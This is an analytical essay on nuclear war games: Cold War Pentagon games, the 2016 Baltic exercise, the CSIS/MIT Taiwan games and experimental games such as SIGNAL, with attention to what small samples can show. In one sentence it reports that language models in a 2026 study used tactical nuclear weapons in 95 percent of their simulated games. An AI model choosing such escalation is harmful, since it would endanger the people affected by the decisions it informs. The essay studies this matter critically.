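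Pauly suspects that the players did have moral objections. He thinks people in the Pentagon leave moral language out of what they say, so an official who believes a nuclear strike would be wrong will argue that it is unnecessary, because that is more likely to persuade a hard-nosed audience. The RAND games offer some support for this. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, John Emery notes that many of RAND's staff had fled or lived through the Second World War and few were cavalier about nuclear war, yet he found no explicit moral argument in the game records.

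This reply makes the taboo explanation almost impossible to disprove. A moral argument would support it, and a practical argument might conceal a moral one. Even silence would fit a very strong taboo, because people rarely argue about something they take for granted. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2024) quotes Tannenwald's description of the taboo's "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness." The EPSILON 72 team did argue about nuclear use, however awkwardly, so its members did not find it unthinkable.

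Practical language is also a poor guide to behavior. The language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tended to discuss nuclear weapons in purely practical terms too, and they used tactical ones in 95 percent of their games.

A better sign of a taboo may be how players reacted when somebody proposed a nuclear strike. In the closing discussion of one Vietnam game, a player suggested using a single nuclear weapon to give the Vietnamese a reason to quit, as he thought had happened with Japan in 1945. According to the transcript, the room laughed and nobody backed him. The laughter suggests that the others were reacting to a broken social rule rather than judging the risk of retaliation or the choice of targets. The transcript doesn't name the player, but Pauly suspects he was General Curtis LeMay, who played at about that time. If so, the others may have laughed only because the suggestion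 was typical of him.

The strength of the case for a taboo also depends on how one classifies concern for reputation. Ludvik treats it as a calculation of consequences. Goddard and Larkin cite the same finding, that players feared looking like warmongers, as support for a moral or social explanation. Both readings are defensible. A leader can fear a bad reputation without sharing the moral view behind it, but he would not get that reputation unless many other people held that view. If concern for reputation counts as an effect of the taboo, the number of games supporting the taboo rises from two or three to at least eight. While still a doctoral student, Pauly gave a talk on this research called *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, but the published title refers only to "nuclear restraint."

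### Whether players meant what they said

Ludvik's most basic caution is that players know a game has no real consequences. Pauly replies that the players took the games very seriously. They worried about escalation while sitting in a Pentagon basement, and several of their games were about a war then under way. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, then a Pentagon aide, remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are." Ludvik accepts this as evidence that the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions.

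The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. Players might be more willing to order a nuclear strike because nobody dies in a simulated one, which would make their restraint more impressive. But they might also be more willing to accept defeat because, as one player put it, a team that loses is not losing "for keeps." Blue can give up Berlin in a game without affecting anyone in the real city, whereas a president who refuses to use nuclear weapons may have to accept an actual defeat. McNaughton's remark is good evidence that games feel like crises, but it doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

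Players may also have performed for their colleagues and superiors. The transcripts leave out names, but everyone in the room knew who was speaking. Pauly's reputation category combines the fear that the United States would become known as the country that turned to nuclear weapons with an official's fear of becoming known as "the person that brought up the option." The second fear might keep an official quiet whatever he thought of the option. Officials in a real crisis have careers to protect too, so this pressure is partly realistic. But it makes the games better evidence about advisers than about a president, who has no superior to impress.

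A strong personality can also distort a game. In the file of one MIT game, Pauly found a research assistant's note saying it would be no exaggeration to call Walt Rostow the Blue team. Without the note, a historian would have mistaken one man's opinions for a group's decision. Pauly concedes that one player may have dominated other games without anyone recording it.

### Which games anyone can read

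Pauly had to piece many games together from invitations, letters and reports scattered across archives. The best source is a stenographer's transcript of the closing discussion, but the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* includes one only for the senior players, with extracts from the "action-level" discussion. Archivists have also withheld some papers. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets* mark where documents were removed from a file, and one Hoover listing includes ten such items alongside 20 game reports.

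Pauly answers that secrecy does less damage to the record of war games than to the record of real crises. In his experience, censors remove facts about the real world, such as what a weapon can do, and leave in the players' decisions, which were only hypothetical. But the censors of the Proud Prophet report removed the players' decisions as well. If censors did the same to earlier games that went nuclear, the declassified records would make players look more restrained than they were. This is only a suspicion, since the records of the two games with nuclear use in Pauly's sample were released.

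The archival publisher ProQuest (2016) advertised a set of declassified documents from 1969 to 1976 that includes war games in which players used nuclear weapons for "signaling." Those games may fall outside Pauly's dates or criteria, but they show that other samples could produce a higher count.

According to Tecott, scholars who use old games need to know how far the designers were trying to teach a lesson. The Hoover Institution describes two games from 1966, with 95 players in total, in which China privately threatened to attack Indian cities with nuclear weapons. The designers meant to educate the players and the officials who would read the report.

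### The BETA games and 1983

Pauly found nuclear use only in the BETA series. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma II-67 and Beta I Game Report* describes BETA I-67 and II-67 as senior-level games that ran side by side in the Pentagon between 20 April and 16 May 1967. Both games dealt with the effects of new strategic weapons, especially ballistic missile defenses. If these are Pauly's two cases, they are hardly independent.

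In the BETA game that Pauly describes, the Soviet Union seized West Berlin and NATO tried to fight its way back through East Germany with conventional forces. When Soviet forces pinned down a couple of its divisions, NATO used tactical nuclear weapons to keep moving up the autobahn. The Soviets responded in kind, and the tactical nuclear war went on for some time.

Blue then fired nuclear weapons from submarines in the Atlantic. Blue considered these strikes part of the battle in Germany, but Control ruled that they came from outside the theater of war. Long before the nuclear fighting, Red had given Control a contingency plan to answer such strikes by attacking military targets in the continental United States. Control carried out the plan without asking whether Red still wanted to. Blue struck back, and the game ended in global nuclear war. In the closing discussion, Red's players said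 they had been bluffing and complained that Control had given them no chance to stop. Pauly is inclined to believe them, though he notes that they were speaking in hindsight.

Pauly attributes the outcome to misperception. That explains the last step, though Control's ruling also mattered a great deal there. It does not explain the first step, when Blue chose to use tactical nuclear weapons against an enemy that had its own because its conventional attack was failing. Fear of retaliation, the reason players in the other games gave most often for holding back, did not stop Blue. The nuclear war in Proud Prophet began in much the same way, with Blue's conventional forces losing in Germany.

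The rank of the players does not explain why these games turned out differently from the rest. Proud Prophet had a secretary of defense behind its Blue team, and BETA was also a senior-level game. Experience does seem to make players more cautious. The Pentagon once invited business executives and entertainment figures, including the cartoonist Milton Caniff, and the hosts were surprised at how ready their guests were to go nuclear. Ludvik adds that Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than officials. But if experience encourages caution, we would expect the senior players in 1983 to have shown restraint.

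Length alone does not explain nuclear use either, because the RAND game of April 1956 took up most of a month without any. Length may matter mainly because it gives a conventional war time to go badly.

The military situation is a more promising explanation. The Berlin players saw only limited fighting, and in the 1964 Vietnam games Blue was stuck but did not face the destruction of an American army. Michaels argues that because no war or crisis since 1945 has led to nuclear use, a believable scenario for it should be considerably worse than any of them or include something new. BETA and Proud Prophet both meet that standard. Their results are compatible with the restraint Pauly found elsewhere, because officials may hold back in most crises and still use nuclear weapons when they are losing a major war.

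Doctrine may have contributed as much as desperation to Blue's use of nuclear weapons. In Pauly's account of BETA, Blue was following its war plans, which called for nuclear weapons when a conventional war went badly. Blue was also following such plans in Proud Prophet, so neither game can show whether desperation or instructions led it to use the weapons. Pauly has said he would like to see people rerun some of the old games with the same scenarios and events. A useful variation would be to keep Blue's divisions pinned down in East Germany but remove the war plan.

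## Playing one scenario more than once: the Baltic and Taiwan games

In 2016, two groups of officials in Barack Obama's administration played the same nuclear crisis about a month apart. In the scenario, Russia had used a nuclear weapon against NATO during a war in the Baltic region. The first group decided against a nuclear response, but the second, made up of their superiors, decided in favor of one. In 2024, researchers from MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the results of 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Three of the runs ended in general nuclear war.

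### The Baltic game

The journalist Fred Kaplan revealed the 2016 game in his book *The Bomb* (2020). The Insider's *Not waiting but preparing* summarizes his account. In the game, Russia invades a Baltic state, NATO starts to win on the ground, and Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or at a base in Germany.

The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, played first. They began by discussing which nuclear weapons to use and where. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, then argued that Russia had given the United States a rare chance to unite the world against it. He said a nuclear response would waste that chance, make nuclear weapons look like ordinary tools of war, and not end the fighting any sooner. After hours of debate, the others agreed that at least the first response should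 be conventional. Those who agreed included General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Philip Breedlove, NATO's commander in Europe. Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, suggested printing T-shirts with the slogan "Deputies should run the world," according to Eric Schlosser's *The threat of nuclear war is growing by the day*.

The cabinet secretaries and military chiefs of the Principals Committee heard the same argument and rejected it. Ashton Carter, the secretary of defense, said that America's alliances depended on its readiness to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken of the State Department took no side. The group then had trouble finding a target. A strike on Kaliningrad, which is Russian territory, might provoke a strike on the United States, and hitting the Russian troops in the Baltic state would kill an ally's civilians.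 Most of the group settled on Belarus, a Russian ally that had no part in the invasion. Kaplan said in Rachel Martin's NPR interview *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022) that the game stopped there and nobody wanted to play the next move.

All of this depends on Kaplan. He told Dawn Stover (2020), in *Trump's nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of "The Bomb"*, that nobody had reported the game before, and both The Insider and Schlosser credit his book. His own versions differ a little. In Stover's interview, which the editors condensed, the principals never find a target, and Belarus does not come up. Schlosser dates the game to the summer of 2016, but Breedlove had given up his NATO command in early May. These problems are small, but no record has been released that could settle them. The accounts also don't mention a Red team, so the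 "war game" may have been a tabletop exercise with nobody playing Russia.

If Kaplan has the outline right, officials of one government gave opposite answers to the same scenario within about a month. Someone who knew only about the deputies' session would have concluded that American leaders would hold back from nuclear use. Rank may explain the difference, but two sessions are too few to tell, and the principals already had the deputies' recommendation when they played. Concern for their reputation with allies pushed the principals toward nuclear use, whereas concern for reputation was a reason for restraint in the Cold War games Reid Pauly studied.

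A third exercise ended the same way as the principals' session. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the secretary of defense, took part in a short game at Strategic Command in which Russia fired a low-yield weapon at a NATO site. The Cipher Brief reports that the stand-in president approved a low-yield strike on an unnamed Russian target. Pentagon officials described the game to reporters the next day. They had announced a new low-yield warhead earlier that month, so publicity may have been part of the purpose. The Russian strike was written into the scenario in all three sessions, so none of them provides evidence about whether Russia would use nuclear weapons.

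### How the Taiwan games worked

In *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham asked what creates the most pressure to use nuclear weapons first and what happens afterward. They let the players decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Department paid for the research, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's summary, *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*.

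The game had Chinese, American and Japanese teams, and the American team also controlled Taiwan's forces. The 85 players came from government, the military, universities and think tanks, and all but one played only once. About a third were senior figures, such as generals, admirals and former high officials. Roughly a quarter of the players on the China teams were experts on China, enough to put one on half the teams.

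The war was set in 2028. China had mobilized for 30 days before invading, and the United States had begun to respond halfway through that mobilization. Japan stayed neutral unless attacked but let American forces use its bases. No other country took advantage of the war. The United States had about 1,550 nuclear warheads to China's 840, and neither had put its nuclear forces on higher alert beforehand. Each turn covered three and a half days, and Control used tables of probabilities to decide battles.

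Players acted as regional military commanders, so they could only recommend a nuclear strike or a ceasefire. Control played both governments and made the decision. It told the players that the governments would handle political and moral questions. Control approved every request, without telling the players it would, because the designers wanted to see as much nuclear play as possible.

After each turn, a team could offer the other side a ceasefire. The harshest terms required either the Chinese troops on Taiwan to surrender or the Americans to withdraw from the area. Under the two compromises, China would either bring its troops home and get its prisoners back or keep the part of the island it held, which the designers called an enclave.

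The designers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each two or three times. The versions varied in whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons and in what American forces could strike on the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons: nothing, only targets that were clearly not nuclear, or any target.

### What happened in the 15 games

Five games ended with China withdrawing its troops and five with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan. Three ended in general nuclear war, with hundreds of millions of deaths. One returned to the prewar situation, and one reached no result. Nobody used nuclear weapons in five of the games. In two more, China only carried out a nuclear test or set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to damage electronics. The other eight included nuclear attacks on forces or territory.

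| Game | First nuclear attack | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | China hits the Taiwanese leadership's bunker | The US fights on; China threatens Japan; the US strikes the Chinese city of Ningbo | General nuclear war |
| 4 | China hits Taiwanese troops | Each side attacks the other's nuclear forces; the US then strikes cities | General nuclear war |
| 5 | China hits Taiwanese troops | The US destroys the Chinese force on Taiwan with about ten small weapons | Prewar situation |
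| 6 | The US fires over 1,000 warheads at China's nuclear forces | China strikes back and later hits Honolulu | Enclave |
| 9 | China hits Taiwanese troops | The US fights on until Japan insists on a ceasefire | Enclave |
| 10 | China fires about 50 weapons at US warships | The US hits early-warning sites with conventional weapons; both sides destroy cities | General nuclear war |
| 11 | China hits air bases in Japan and targets on Taiwan | The US attacks China's nuclear forces; China hits Alaska and Hawaii | Enclave |
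| 13 | China hits Taiwanese troops | The US accepts China's terms | Enclave |

The report contradicts itself on who attacked cities first in game 10. Its main text describes all three general nuclear wars as the result of American teams striking Chinese cities, or military targets inside them. Its appendix records that in game 10 China issued a 24-hour ultimatum and then attacked American cities. In both accounts, attacks on cities led to more such attacks in all three wars. But if the appendix is right, only two games support the warning about American teams choosing such targets.

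### Losing a war, and how to stop one

In seven of the eight games, a China team used nuclear weapons first because it was losing. Between the third and fifth weeks, China usually ran short of ships to supply its troops on Taiwan. Players feared that a visible defeat, with tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers taken prisoner, might bring down the Communist Party. They used nuclear weapons in the hope of saving the invasion, a choice Cancian and colleagues call "gambling for resurrection."

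The American team that launched the first strike in game 6 also thought it was losing. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, which Control considered normal for a war the United States would probably win. In game 7, another American team that feared losing offered China an enclave. China also feared losing and accepted because it believed its fleet was about to be destroyed.

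This agrees with BETA and Proud Prophet, where Blue turned to nuclear weapons when its conventional forces were failing. But the designers largely determined how often China would be in that position. They built the nuclear game on an earlier conventional one, and CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that the invasion failed in most versions of that game. If the tables had favored China, the American teams might have been in that position more often.

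Many players said they were committed to avoiding nuclear use, and some mentioned the need to preserve the global taboo, although Control had told them to think about military usefulness. Officials in Pauly's games rarely spoke that way. Still, the players here knew that a superior was supposed to weigh the moral questions, which may have made it easier for others among them to recommend a strike.

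The paper on the Taiwan games concludes that diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to keep China from gambling on nuclear weapons. It advises the United States to agree with its allies, before any war, on terms that would let China save face. There would be no time to work them out during a war, since the armistice talks in Korea took almost two years. The paper describes an imagined meeting in a bunker outside Beijing, where the party's leader hears that only nuclear weapons can save the invasion and asks what messages have come from the Americans. He might hear that Congress has just recognized Taiwan's independence, or that China can have its troops and prisoners back.

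The advice is sensible, and some of the play supports it. In game 5, after American nuclear weapons had wiped out the Chinese force on Taiwan, the China team nearly continued the nuclear war and stopped only when the United States promised not to recognize Taiwan's independence. But the designers varied the rules on mainland strikes and China's weapons, not the terms on offer, so they cannot say how many nuclear attacks a better offer would have prevented. Control also approved every ceasefire the teams agreed on, whereas in a real war an angry Congress, the Taiwanese government or the Chinese leadership might reject one.

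### What three in fifteen can tell anyone

Three general nuclear wars in 15 games is 20 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval for the long-run rate, meaning the share if the same game were run thousands of times, goes from about 4 to 48 percent. At a long-run rate of 48 percent, 15 games would produce three or fewer nuclear wars only about one time in 40, and at about 4 percent they would produce three or more just as rarely. Rates outside those limits would make such a result even less likely.

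We can learn much less from a single game. Proud Prophet was played once and escalated, so its observed escalation rate is 100 percent. But even if the true rate were only one in 40, this result would have a 2.5 percent chance of occurring, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The same calculation applies to other claims based on these games.

| Result | Share | Exact 95% interval |
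|---|---|---|
| One run, one escalation (Proud Prophet) | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| Nuclear response in two of three sessions on a Russian strike | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| General nuclear war in 3 of 15 Taiwan games | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| General nuclear war in 3 of the 8 Taiwan games with nuclear attacks | 38% | 9% to 76% |
| Chinese nuclear response to conventional strikes on the mainland, 0 of 10 games at most | 0% | 0% to 31% |

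The last row matters because the report advises the United States to be more willing to strike the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons. No China team seriously considered a nuclear response to such strikes, but the rules allowed the strikes in only ten games. A one-in-five risk of a nuclear response would be very serious, yet it could easily fail to show up in ten games. There is even less evidence on deliberate conventional attacks against China's nuclear forces, because only one American team tried a campaign of them. The China team reacted calmly, but that game, game 2, later ended in general nuclear war for what the report treats as other reasons.

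Readers have also drawn opposite lessons about whether a nuclear war can stay limited. *Nuclear War Games*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on Proud Prophet and the Taiwan report, concludes that nobody can control nuclear escalation on the battlefield once it starts. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, ran its own tabletop exercise on Taiwan and concluded that the two sides could keep a nuclear war below the level of a large strategic exchange. In the CSIS and MIT games, five of the eight wars with nuclear attacks stopped short of general war. One of those five, game 6, is hard to call limited, because the American attack would have killed at least 10 million people in China at once. The wording in the CSIS and MIT report, that nuclear war cannot "reliably" be controlled, fits the results better than either claim.

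Running more games would narrow the interval. Twelve nuclear wars in 60 games would also be 20 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 32 percent, but 60 games with teams of the same size would need about 340 players. The result would still only describe how often this game ends in nuclear war when similar people play it under the same rules. It would not describe even that very well, because the 15 runs were a mixture of six versions that may have had different rates of nuclear war.

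The authors say clearly that the frequency of nuclear use in their games is not an estimate of its probability in a real war over Taiwan. More runs would not make it one. Every game began with an invasion that may never happen. Control approved every nuclear request, whereas the authors expect that real political leaders would refuse more often. It also approved every ceasefire, which probably made some wars end too easily. Taiwan had no team of its own and could not surrender, and Americans made China's decisions. These choices bias the result in different directions by unknown amounts.

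A language model can play a game many more times than people can. For a companion paper to its exercise, the Heritage Foundation (2026) had one model play both sides of a Taiwan war 100 times, with randomly varied assumptions about such things as alliance unity and appetite for risk. The 100 runs give a fairly precise picture of what that model does with those instructions, but repeating the game does not make the model's decisions any more like those of a Chinese or American leader.

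### The dispute over the American arsenal

Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, used the Taiwan games to argue against building more nuclear weapons than the United States already plans. Seven China teams used nuclear weapons even though they knew that the United States had more of them and could devastate China. He reasons that it made no difference to these teams whether the United States might retaliate with 300 warheads or 1,000. No American team said it lacked a suitable weapon for a response. When American teams attacked China's nuclear forces, enough mobile missiles survived for China to hit the United States and get an enclave. He concludes that more warheads would have added nothing to deterrence.

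The games give this argument some support. Nobody on those seven teams worried about the size of the American arsenal, and somebody should have if a larger one would deter a losing China from using nuclear weapons. The report's appendix also records a third American attack on China's nuclear forces, in game 4, which is missing from the report's discussion of such attacks. It led to general nuclear war, so including it would strengthen the report's case against them.

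But the American arsenal was the same size in every game, so the designers could observe that players did not talk about its size, but not what players would have done if it had been larger or smaller. The statement that American superiority played no role is also too strong. According to the appendix, the China team in game 1, which never used nuclear weapons, decided against a substantial increase in nuclear readiness partly because the United States had superior nuclear forces.

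A bigger problem is that every game began after China had decided to invade. Supporters of a larger arsenal hope it would discourage China from invading at all, but the games could only show whether superiority stops a government that has taken that risk and is now losing. Superiority might fail at that point and still have prevented other wars from starting.

Nobody asked for a new weapon, but this is not very informative either, because players chose from the list they had and had little reason during a game to ask for a missile that does not exist. It does suggest that the current list was long enough for the responses they had in mind. The authors' preferred nuclear response, a small strike on Chinese forces in Taiwan, needed ten weapons at most. However, only one team tried it, so the evidence that it works is no stronger than the evidence from Proud Prophet that limited strikes fail.

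Matthew Cancian describes several arguments for a larger or more varied American arsenal. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig holds that a larger arsenal deters better because it would do more damage in retaliation and could destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they were fired. In 2023 a congressional commission on nuclear strategy said the United States needed more weapons because China's buildup was creating more targets. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, who worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, worry that Russia, China and North Korea might act together. Other writers want more kinds of tactical and theater weapons, to match what Russia and China have.

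The Taiwan games are weakest as a reply to Narang and Vaddi, because the designers assumed that no other country would take advantage of the war. American players kept bringing up Russia anyway, and the 2024 report acknowledges that planning for two wars at once might require more weapons. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a game with simultaneous wars in the Baltic and Korea. Its designers wrote a Russian nuclear attack and a North Korean nuclear demonstration into the scenario, so the game is better suited to studying how to respond to these events than to studying whether a larger arsenal would have prevented them.

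Those who favor more weapons can cite games too. The Heritage Foundation concluded from its exercise that the United States would run badly short of nonstrategic nuclear weapons, which include tactical and theater weapons. The CSIS and MIT teams found no such shortage. Heritage had already called for more of these weapons in 2024, and an exercise that agrees with its sponsor's existing policy deserves some suspicion. The Taiwan games deserve the same suspicion, although the published report at least summarizes every run, including details that count against its conclusions.

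The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, varied the size of China's arsenal across two exercises in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China's Nuclear Arsenal More Survivable in Taiwan Conflict* reports that the larger and more varied arsenal gave Red, the team playing China, more ways to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Red used a nuclear weapon in the exercise set in 2030, when it had the larger arsenal, but not in the one set in 2027. If Red had a 50 percent chance of using one in each exercise, regardless of its arsenal, this result would still occur one time in four. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), on nuclear coercion in a long war over Taiwan, also relies on two exercises.

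With 15 games, CSIS and MIT could make a slightly better comparison. Counting high-altitude explosions, China teams were the first to set off a nuclear weapon in five of the eight games in which they had no low-yield weapons and in four of the seven in which they had them. Those shares are almost equal, but with so few games in each group, even a large effect of having low-yield weapons could have gone undetected.

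Cancian's other objections do not depend much on the games. He argues that new nuclear weapons would take money from the bombers, submarines and anti-ship missiles that might prevent an invasion, and would make arms control with China harder. He also fears that a larger arsenal would tempt a president to strike first. He cites the games here, noting that American first use "never paid off" in them, though it happened only once, in game 6. To test whether a larger arsenal would deter an invasion, designers would have to give one to a randomly chosen half of the American teams and let China decide whether to invade.

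## Experiments: what changes players' choices and whether role-play predicts real ones

A war game becomes an experiment when many groups play the same scenario and researchers randomly choose which groups get a changed feature, such as a new weapon. Random assignment splits cautious and aggressive players about evenly between the two versions.

Researchers give up much realism to run war games as experiments. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) describe the compromises in one such game, about escalation between nuclear-armed states. They replaced Control, the staff who rule on moves, with fixed rules, because people ruling by judgment can't treat every group alike. Players had to learn the rules quickly, so the designers left out most of the detail of a real war. They also invented the countries, and found in early tests that even a superficial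 resemblance to a real country changed how people played.

### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

Many strategists worry about hackers getting into the systems that carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. A government that expected to lose the ability to launch might fire first. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this fear against the possibilities that uncertainty about hacking makes leaders more careful, or that the danger comes from leaders who trust their own cyber weapons too much.

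Over two years, 580 people played in 115 teams, some online and the rest at sessions in the United States, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent were American, and 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. They included naval officers, nuclear specialists, Silicon Valley technologists and graduate students.

Each team had four to six members and acted as the cabinet of "Our State." In the first crisis, "Other State," a nuclear-armed neighbor of equal strength, stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second, Other State invades and readies its nuclear forces, and the players hear that it is considering a nuclear first strike. For each crisis, the team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of sixteen actions.

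The experiment assigned each team's scenario at random. Players learned from one handout whether they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They learned from another whether Other State had the same kind of weapon to use against them.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the cyber weapon, first crisis | Used the cyber weapon, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
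|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | About 23% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, the percentages for the second crisis mean that roughly nine teams used them, all from the half of the sample that had the cyber weapon. If that weapon made no difference, all nine would come from that half only about once in 500 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the gap between 21 and 11 percent is only about three teams, which could easily be luck.

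The teams that had only the weakness did not rush to fire first, which counts against the original fear. It is harder to say that the weakness made them more careful, because the teams with neither the weapon nor the weakness also used no nuclear weapons, so the rate could not have been lower. Schneider and colleagues base that claim on what players told them afterward. In the groups with only the weakness, 60 percent of players in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second thought the weakness had led to more nuclear restraint. Some of them doubted that their own missiles would launch.

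### Overconfidence, or less to fear

Schneider and colleagues attribute the nuclear use to overconfidence. The two handouts described the cyber weapon and the weakness in nearly the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. Some teams planned to repair the weakness, although they had read in their handout that nobody knew how. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote about disabling or destroying Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyber attack, nineteen combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned no cyber attack.

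Players got much of this confidence from the handout, which promised "a high probability of success," so a team that believed it was not being overconfident. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence. Slightly more than 30 percent of them planned a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command in the second crisis, even though their handout had told them they had no access to the weapon. Unless they misread the handout, they must have come to the game believing they could carry out such an attack.

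Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation. Players in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied gave it more often than any other reason for holding back. A cyber weapon that stops the enemy from launching removes much of that fear, and one player proposed using it to disarm Other State and then attacking with nuclear weapons, but the team refused. If only fear of retaliation held players back, more of the teams with the cyber weapon should have attacked. About four in five of those with the weapon and no weakness still did not. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a strong nuclear taboo, and they quote a head of state whose team "overruled and impeached" him or her for pushing to use the arsenal. The teams may also have doubted that the cyber weapon would keep working for long enough.

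The experiment gives much weaker support to a second warning, about delegation. Some teams with the weakness planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or to hand the decision to an automatic system. One team told its commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its command system, and planned to tell Other State about this policy. Under that plan, a cyber attack alone could start a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams made such plans, but they give no rate of delegation for any of the four groups, so readers can't tell how much the weakness contributed to these plans.

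The results are limited because no opponent answered the teams' plans and the second crisis was the same whatever a team had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, but it also made the design closer to a tabletop exercise than to a war game. Schneider and colleagues reply that players were thinking about an opponent's reaction, since they wrote many plans such as "if they do this, we will do that," and some saved their cyber weapon for later. The players did consider a reaction, but they had less reason to fear it because no opponent would actually respond.

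The cyber weapon was also far more powerful than any that is likely to exist. The designers made it so on purpose, reasoning that if even this weapon had no effect, weaker ones would have none either. It did have an effect, so what a more realistic weapon would do remains unknown.

### Smaller nuclear weapons in SIGNAL

Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether small nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. A government may be more willing to use a weapon that kills fewer people, but that willingness may make its threats more believable and so better at deterring its enemy. The University of California, Berkeley, and two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, built a game called SIGNAL to test this.

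Three players each run a country on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has slightly better resources. Over five rounds, they compete for points by building towns and bases, acquiring resources and keeping their own territory. In each round, players first put tokens on the map and cards face down on the table to signal what they may do. The back of a card shows whether it is nuclear, but not where its owner will use it, so players can threaten and bluff. They can also talk, trade and make alliances. They then take turns playing some of the cards, and the rules determine the results.

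*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyzes 425 online games. In 209 of them, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and an electromagnetic-pulse weapon that disables the buildings on one. Reddie and Goldblum then gave 208 people a survey that described similar crises and varied the weapons in the same way. The percentages below follow from their published regression results.

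| | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked it first | 9% | 15% |

In the game, the smaller weapons made no detectable difference to the odds of nuclear use. The effect could still be fairly large, since the 95 percent interval runs from a one-third cut in those odds to an increase of more than half. Reddie and Goldblum therefore overstate the result when they summarize the games by saying that nuclear use "appears more likely" with the smaller weapons. Leaving out the last round, when players could strike without fear of a reply, widened the gap slightly, but chance could explain that too.

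In the survey, the smaller weapons nearly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use. Part of this increase may be due to the number of options, because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons had three nuclear actions to choose from instead of one. The difference was no longer statistically significant when only first choices were counted. The smaller weapons also partly replaced the larger ones. The share of respondents who recommended a high-yield strike fell from 33 percent to about 20 percent, while in the games it fell only slightly and the change was not statistically significant.

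The game also includes an opponent who can retaliate. A SIGNAL player who launches a small nuclear strike may lose six hexagons in return, while a survey respondent who recommends one never sees the enemy's response. This could explain why the extra weapons increased nuclear use in the survey but not in the game, although the experiments did not test it. The games may also have had less room for an increase, since players in most of them used nuclear weapons anyway.

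### Why three-quarters of the games went nuclear

A rate of 73 percent is far higher than any in the games that officials played, and the rules help explain why. Letchford and colleagues gave nuclear weapons no special penalty, and using one cost about as much as using other military cards. They chose this design because a built-in penalty would have settled in advance the question they wanted to study. Players could develop their own rules against nuclear use, and some asked each other to promise not to strike first.

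In SIGNAL, three players, usually strangers to one another, compete for points, and a player who uses a nuclear weapon removes colored hexagons from a screen. Some players ignored the game's goals. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, and others fired nuclear weapons at random or to annoy people.

The three-quarters rate is therefore no guide to how often real crises would go nuclear, and Reddie and Goldblum do not offer it as one. They compare two sets of games played under the same rules. An experiment can measure the difference between them well even if both rates are unrealistic, just as a bathroom scale that reads ten pounds too high can still show whether somebody has lost weight. The comparison works only if the error is the same in both sets. A game in which nuclear weapons seem like ordinary pieces might hide the effect of a smaller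 weapon, because the main argument against such weapons is that they weaken the taboo against nuclear use, and these players showed little sign of it.

### Experts and ordinary players

The SIGNAL team planned to compare different kinds of player. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) describes an online version for anyone, a board version for knowledgeable and expert players, and a looser game with a control team, which senior figures played. The online players included volunteers, people recruited through a Berkeley laboratory, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

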